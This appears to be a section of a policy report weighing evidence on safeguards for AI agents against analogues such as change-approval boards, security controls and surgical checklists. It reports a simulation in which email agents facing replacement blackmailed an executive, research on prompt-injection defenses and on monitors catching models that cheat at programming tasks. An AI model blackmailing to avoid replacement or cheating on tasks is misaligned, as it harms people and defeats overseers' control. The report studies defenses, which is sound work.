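*Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (Francesca Gomez, 2025) did test a safeguard on agents. In the simulation, an email agent facing replacement could blackmail an executive, and ten models did so in about 39 per cent of runs on average. The average fell to about 1 per cent when the agent could report its concern through a channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. The scenario is artificial, and a model that recognized it as a test may have behaved better than it would in real use.

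### Experiments on tool limits and monitoring

Researchers have tested limits on agents' tools mostly against attackers who hide instructions in the material an agent reads. In *Progent*, Shi and colleagues (2025) enforced rules on which tools an agent could use and with what inputs. On a standard set of simulated office tasks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 41.2 to 2.2 per cent. Limits can also hinder legitimate work. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a stricter design by Debenedetti and colleagues completed 77 per cent of such tasks, against 84 per cent for an unprotected agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed criteria for judging these limits, and recommends counting wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

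Measures that protect against attackers may not prevent failures that no attacker caused, such as that of PocketOS's agent. Kumar and colleagues found 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm, while all 1,054 cases in one widely used security test begin with an attack. A limit that withholds a permission should work in both situations, provided the software correctly recognizes what to block. A database that blocks all deletions does not depend on a language model's judgment, but a rule that applies to categories of tools may. When Yan had a language model sort tools from their descriptions, a simulated "never" rule missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 per cent of the others.

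There is even less evidence on monitoring, and it mostly concerns detection. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues (2025) used one model to watch another for two kinds of cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the other model's written reasoning and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. Catching an action reduces harm only if someone can stop or reverse it in time. That may not happen, as when OpenAI's staff took hours to act on an alert in July 2026.

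### Approval boards and small releases

Ordinary software has a longer record than autonomous agents. Many companies send proposed changes to a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists outside the team that wrote the change. These boards leave minutes and signatures, and they help companies comply with rules against approving one's own changes.

DORA, a research programme now owned by Google, studies how companies release software. Its *Streamlining change approval* reports no evidence that formal outside approval was associated with fewer failed changes. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by three DORA researchers, called such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. That overstates the finding, because outside approval had no correlation with the failure rate and was worse only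 in that releases and repairs took longer.

DORA recommends that teams have a colleague review each change during development, run automated tests constantly, and release small changes often. Waiting for a board's approval encourages teams to save up their work for large releases, which leave them more changes to check when something breaks.

Most of this research relies on surveys in which the same person typically reports both how the company works and how often its changes fail, so someone who is proud of the team may give flattering answers to both questions. Teams may also release small changes because they are skilled, and companies may send their riskiest changes to a board.

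In Britain, the FCA's 2021 review used company records. It covered more than a million software changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019, an average of 35,000 each, according to King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*. Failed changes accounted for a quarter of the serious incidents. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates, according to Regulation Tomorrow, while major changes were twice as likely as others to lead to an incident.

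Approval boards passed more than 90 per cent of the major changes put to them, and some rejected none all year, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). A high approval rate is weak evidence that boards are ineffective. If 5 per cent of changes were dangerous, a perfect board would approve 95 per cent, and teams may prepare more carefully because they know a board will question them. A board that never rejects anything is harder to defend. The review did find that firms with well-established governance had more successful changes. Similarly, Forrester, a consultancy, reports in *The New Change Management* that good change management was associated with better availability, but sending every change to a board was not.

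A team can have more failures overall, even if each release is less likely to fail, because it releases more often. Ten large releases a month with a 10 per cent failure rate produce one failure on average, while a hundred small ones with a 2 per cent failure rate produce two. The small releases are still safer if each failure affects fewer people and the team can undo it in minutes.

Financial Institutions News reported that firms in the review considered it important to have well-tested plans for reversing a change. Their opinion draws on experience, but it does not measure how much harm the plans prevented. Reversal also has limits, since withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty file did not fix the machines that had already crashed.

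### Security controls and data breaches

Simple comparisons of security spending and breaches can make security look harmful. In *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021), Woods and Böhme reviewed studies in which companies that spent more on security, or installed more updates, suffered more compromises. A large bank, for example, spends more than a small shop because it attracts more criminals. Studies that accounted for how attractive and exposed each organization was generally found that better security went with fewer compromises.

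The clearest results concern particular controls. Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts at Microsoft, where they worked. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, reduced the risk of account takeover by more than 99 per cent overall and by 98.6 per cent when the password had already leaked. Microsoft sells this kind of protection, but the effect is too large to dismiss for that reason.

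In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst and colleagues (2017) followed more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. More security technology was not by itself associated with fewer breaches. It was less effective in hospitals they classified as "symbolic" adopters, meaning those likely to adopt a practice for appearances without building it into their work. They inferred this from characteristics such as a hospital's size, age and ownership, without observing staff, so the label may be wrong for many individual hospitals.

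*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that organizations that invested in security before a breach had fewer later failures, but that the benefit was smaller when outside pressure had forced the investment. Requiring every deployer to adopt a safeguard might therefore prevent fewer failures than the results of early voluntary adopters suggest.

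### Surgical checklists

The surgical safety checklist is the best-known example of a practice that worked impressively for volunteers and much less clearly after an official mandate. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item World Health Organization list in eight hospitals around the world. The surgical team had to stop at set moments and confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, any allergies and whether antibiotics had been given. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared results before and after 101 hospitals there introduced one.

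| | Eight-hospital study: before | After | Ontario: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, but the checklist may still have helped there. The results are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise, but not with anything close to the halving in the first study. If the small fall in deaths was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

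One explanation is that many Ontario teams did not really use the list. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98 per cent of operations, but they were reporting on themselves. *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews with 51 Canadian surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses, 17 of them in Ontario. Interviewees described colleagues who were absent or not listening, little training, and forms marked complete when they were not. An Ontario surgeon said that nurses were "biased to mark it complete" because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Few of those invited agreed to be interviewed, so the study cannot show how common these problems were. According to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, the patient safety expert Lucian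 Leape also thought the reported compliance unlikely, in an editorial published with the Ontario results.

The original eight hospitals had much more help. Each had a local leader, a trained full-time data collector and a visit from the main researchers, who also told staff where their existing practice was weak. Even so, the share of patients who received all six safety steps that Haynes and colleagues measured rose only from 34 to 57 per cent. Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect use of the list, but they measured use by counting completed forms.

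The other explanation is that the first study exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching. *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* points out that earlier research had found that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths, and that North American hospitals already followed several items on the list. The first study's figures partly support this explanation. At its four hospitals in rich countries, one of them in Toronto, the fall in complications was statistically significant, but the fall in deaths, from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, was not.

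Later studies suggest that both explanations are partly right. Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths* describes a voluntary programme in which hospitals adapted the checklist, tried it on a small scale, and had people observe and coach the teams. The death rate at the fourteen hospitals that completed the programme fell from 3.38 to 2.84 per cent over three years, while the rate at South Carolina's other hospitals rose from 3.5 to 3.71 per cent (Mathias 2017). Hospitals willing to finish a twelve-step programme may have been improving anyway. Haugen and colleagues (2015) addressed that problem in Norway by introducing the checklist to surgical departments in random order. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent, but the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant.

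The comparison with software is an inference, but the incentive is the same. If a regulator asks what share of an agent's payments a person approved, a company can report 100 per cent by having someone click "approve" on every one. A better question is how many planted errors the approvers caught.

### Symbolic compliance

Courts can make this problem worse by accepting the existence of a practice as proof of compliance. Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied what happened after Congress banned job discrimination in 1964 without spelling out what employers had to do. Companies responded with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and internal complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers promoted these as the way to comply, and judges gradually came to see them as signs of a law-abiding employer. Edelman called them symbolic structures. They varied in how much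 they changed the way a company treated people, and some changed very little.

In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to treat the mere existence of compliance structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, without examining whether the structures worked. This was most common when the claimant had little power and when the case depended on something a judge could not observe directly.

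Both conditions are likely to hold in a case about an agent. The claimant may be a customer with a £300 dispute and no access to the logs, and a judge cannot see how attentive a reviewer was. A written risk policy is much easier to put in evidence. The analogy is imperfect, since Edelman studied discrimination law, and in cases about software some judges and regulators have examined whether controls worked, not just whether they were documented. The SEC, for example, penalized Merrill Lynch for setting limits too high to be effective.

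Some formal structures do change outcomes. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, examined 708 American workplaces over three decades. Making a particular person or committee responsible for progress did most to increase the share of women and Black people in management, while diversity training and rating managers on diversity did least. A court that treated all of these practices as equal evidence of good faith would reward the least effective as much as the most effective.

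A good argument for documentation is that without records nobody can audit an agent, learn from its mistakes or prove what it did to a customer. Rite Aid could not tell how often its alerts were false because employees recorded so few outcomes, and Air Canada had nothing to offer in its defence. Deployers also need research on incident rates, which depends on someone counting the incidents.

This reply is strongest for records that the work itself produces, such as test results, command logs and reviewers' corrections, and weaker for a statement that somebody did the work. A team can often have the first kind with almost no extra effort. DORA points out that when colleagues use their existing software to review changes, their comments and approvals are saved automatically and also satisfy the rule against approving one's own work. A judge can tell the two kinds apart by asking whether a record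 would have looked different if the work had been done badly. A log of reviewers' corrections would have looked different, but the completed checklist in Ontario often would not.

### Sorting the practices

In this table, a practice is "effective" if there is reasonable evidence that it reduces harm. In several cases that evidence comes from other fields. A practice is "rewarded" if having it has helped someone, or lacking it has counted against them, before a court or regulator or under a statute.

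| Group | Practices |
|---|---|
| Rewarded and effective | Hard limits; testing before release; prompt refunds |
| Rewarded, with weak evidence | Human approval of every action; outside approval boards; written risk programmes |
| Effective but little rewarded | Small, staged releases that are easy to reverse; an independent check that can block or pause the agent |
| Unknown | Legal sign-off; live monitoring; rehearsed stop controls; reports to authorities; candid incident reports |

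Hard limits have the strongest case for being in the top group. The SEC requires them of brokers, and Citigroup's limits contained much of its trading error. Shi's and Yan's experiments bear directly on agents, although both were simulations. The case for including testing is inferred from ordinary software. The survey evidence there is modest, but it is clear how testing prevents harm, since a single run would have exposed CrowdStrike's fault. Testing will be less effective against an agent's rare mistakes. Refunds reduce harm by giving people their money back, and regulators treat them as a mitigating factor. The hospital programmes that offered early compensation don't show whether refunds also make the next error less likely, because they measured claims and costs rather than injuries.

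The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but experiments on human reviewers have given mixed results. People in Yan's study let through 40 per cent of the excess actions even when each action needed their approval. Requiring approval for only a few dangerous actions may work much better. This seems likely given what is known about people who face too many warnings, but nobody appears to have tested it on deployed agents. Approval boards are placed in the second group by inference from software surveys. Written programmes can earn organizations legal protection in Ohio and Texas, but there is no good evidence that adopting a framework reduces harm from agents, and the hospital security studies suggest that the benefit depends on how seriously an organization takes it.

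Small, staged releases are in the third group because neither Ohio's nor Texas's law offers anything specific for them, though a court could count them as evidence of care. Their effectiveness is again inferred from software. The evidence for an independent check that can block or pause an agent comes from research on agents, specifically Gomez's simulation and the estimate based on *SEAM*. The placement of this check is the least certain in the table, and a single good trial on a working agent could confirm or overturn it.

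"Unknown" describes the evidence, so a practice with that label may still be useful. Proper legal advice would have prevented Robodebt if ministers had acted on it, but nobody has compared organizations that obtain such advice with those that do not. Monitoring can detect misconduct in experiments, but no study has shown how much harm it prevents in actual use. Reports to authorities could warn other deployers if the authorities share what they learn. Candid incident reports should help engineers repair a system, but American rules on legal privilege give companies a reason not to write them.

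Deployers still have to decide whether to adopt these practices before the research exists, and they can use rough estimates to do so. Suppose a company rehearses its stop control four times a year, and each rehearsal takes $2,000 of staff time. That comes to $80,000 over ten years. If an agent malfunctions once in that time and costs the company $10,000 a minute, the rehearsals pay for themselves by helping staff stop it eight minutes sooner.
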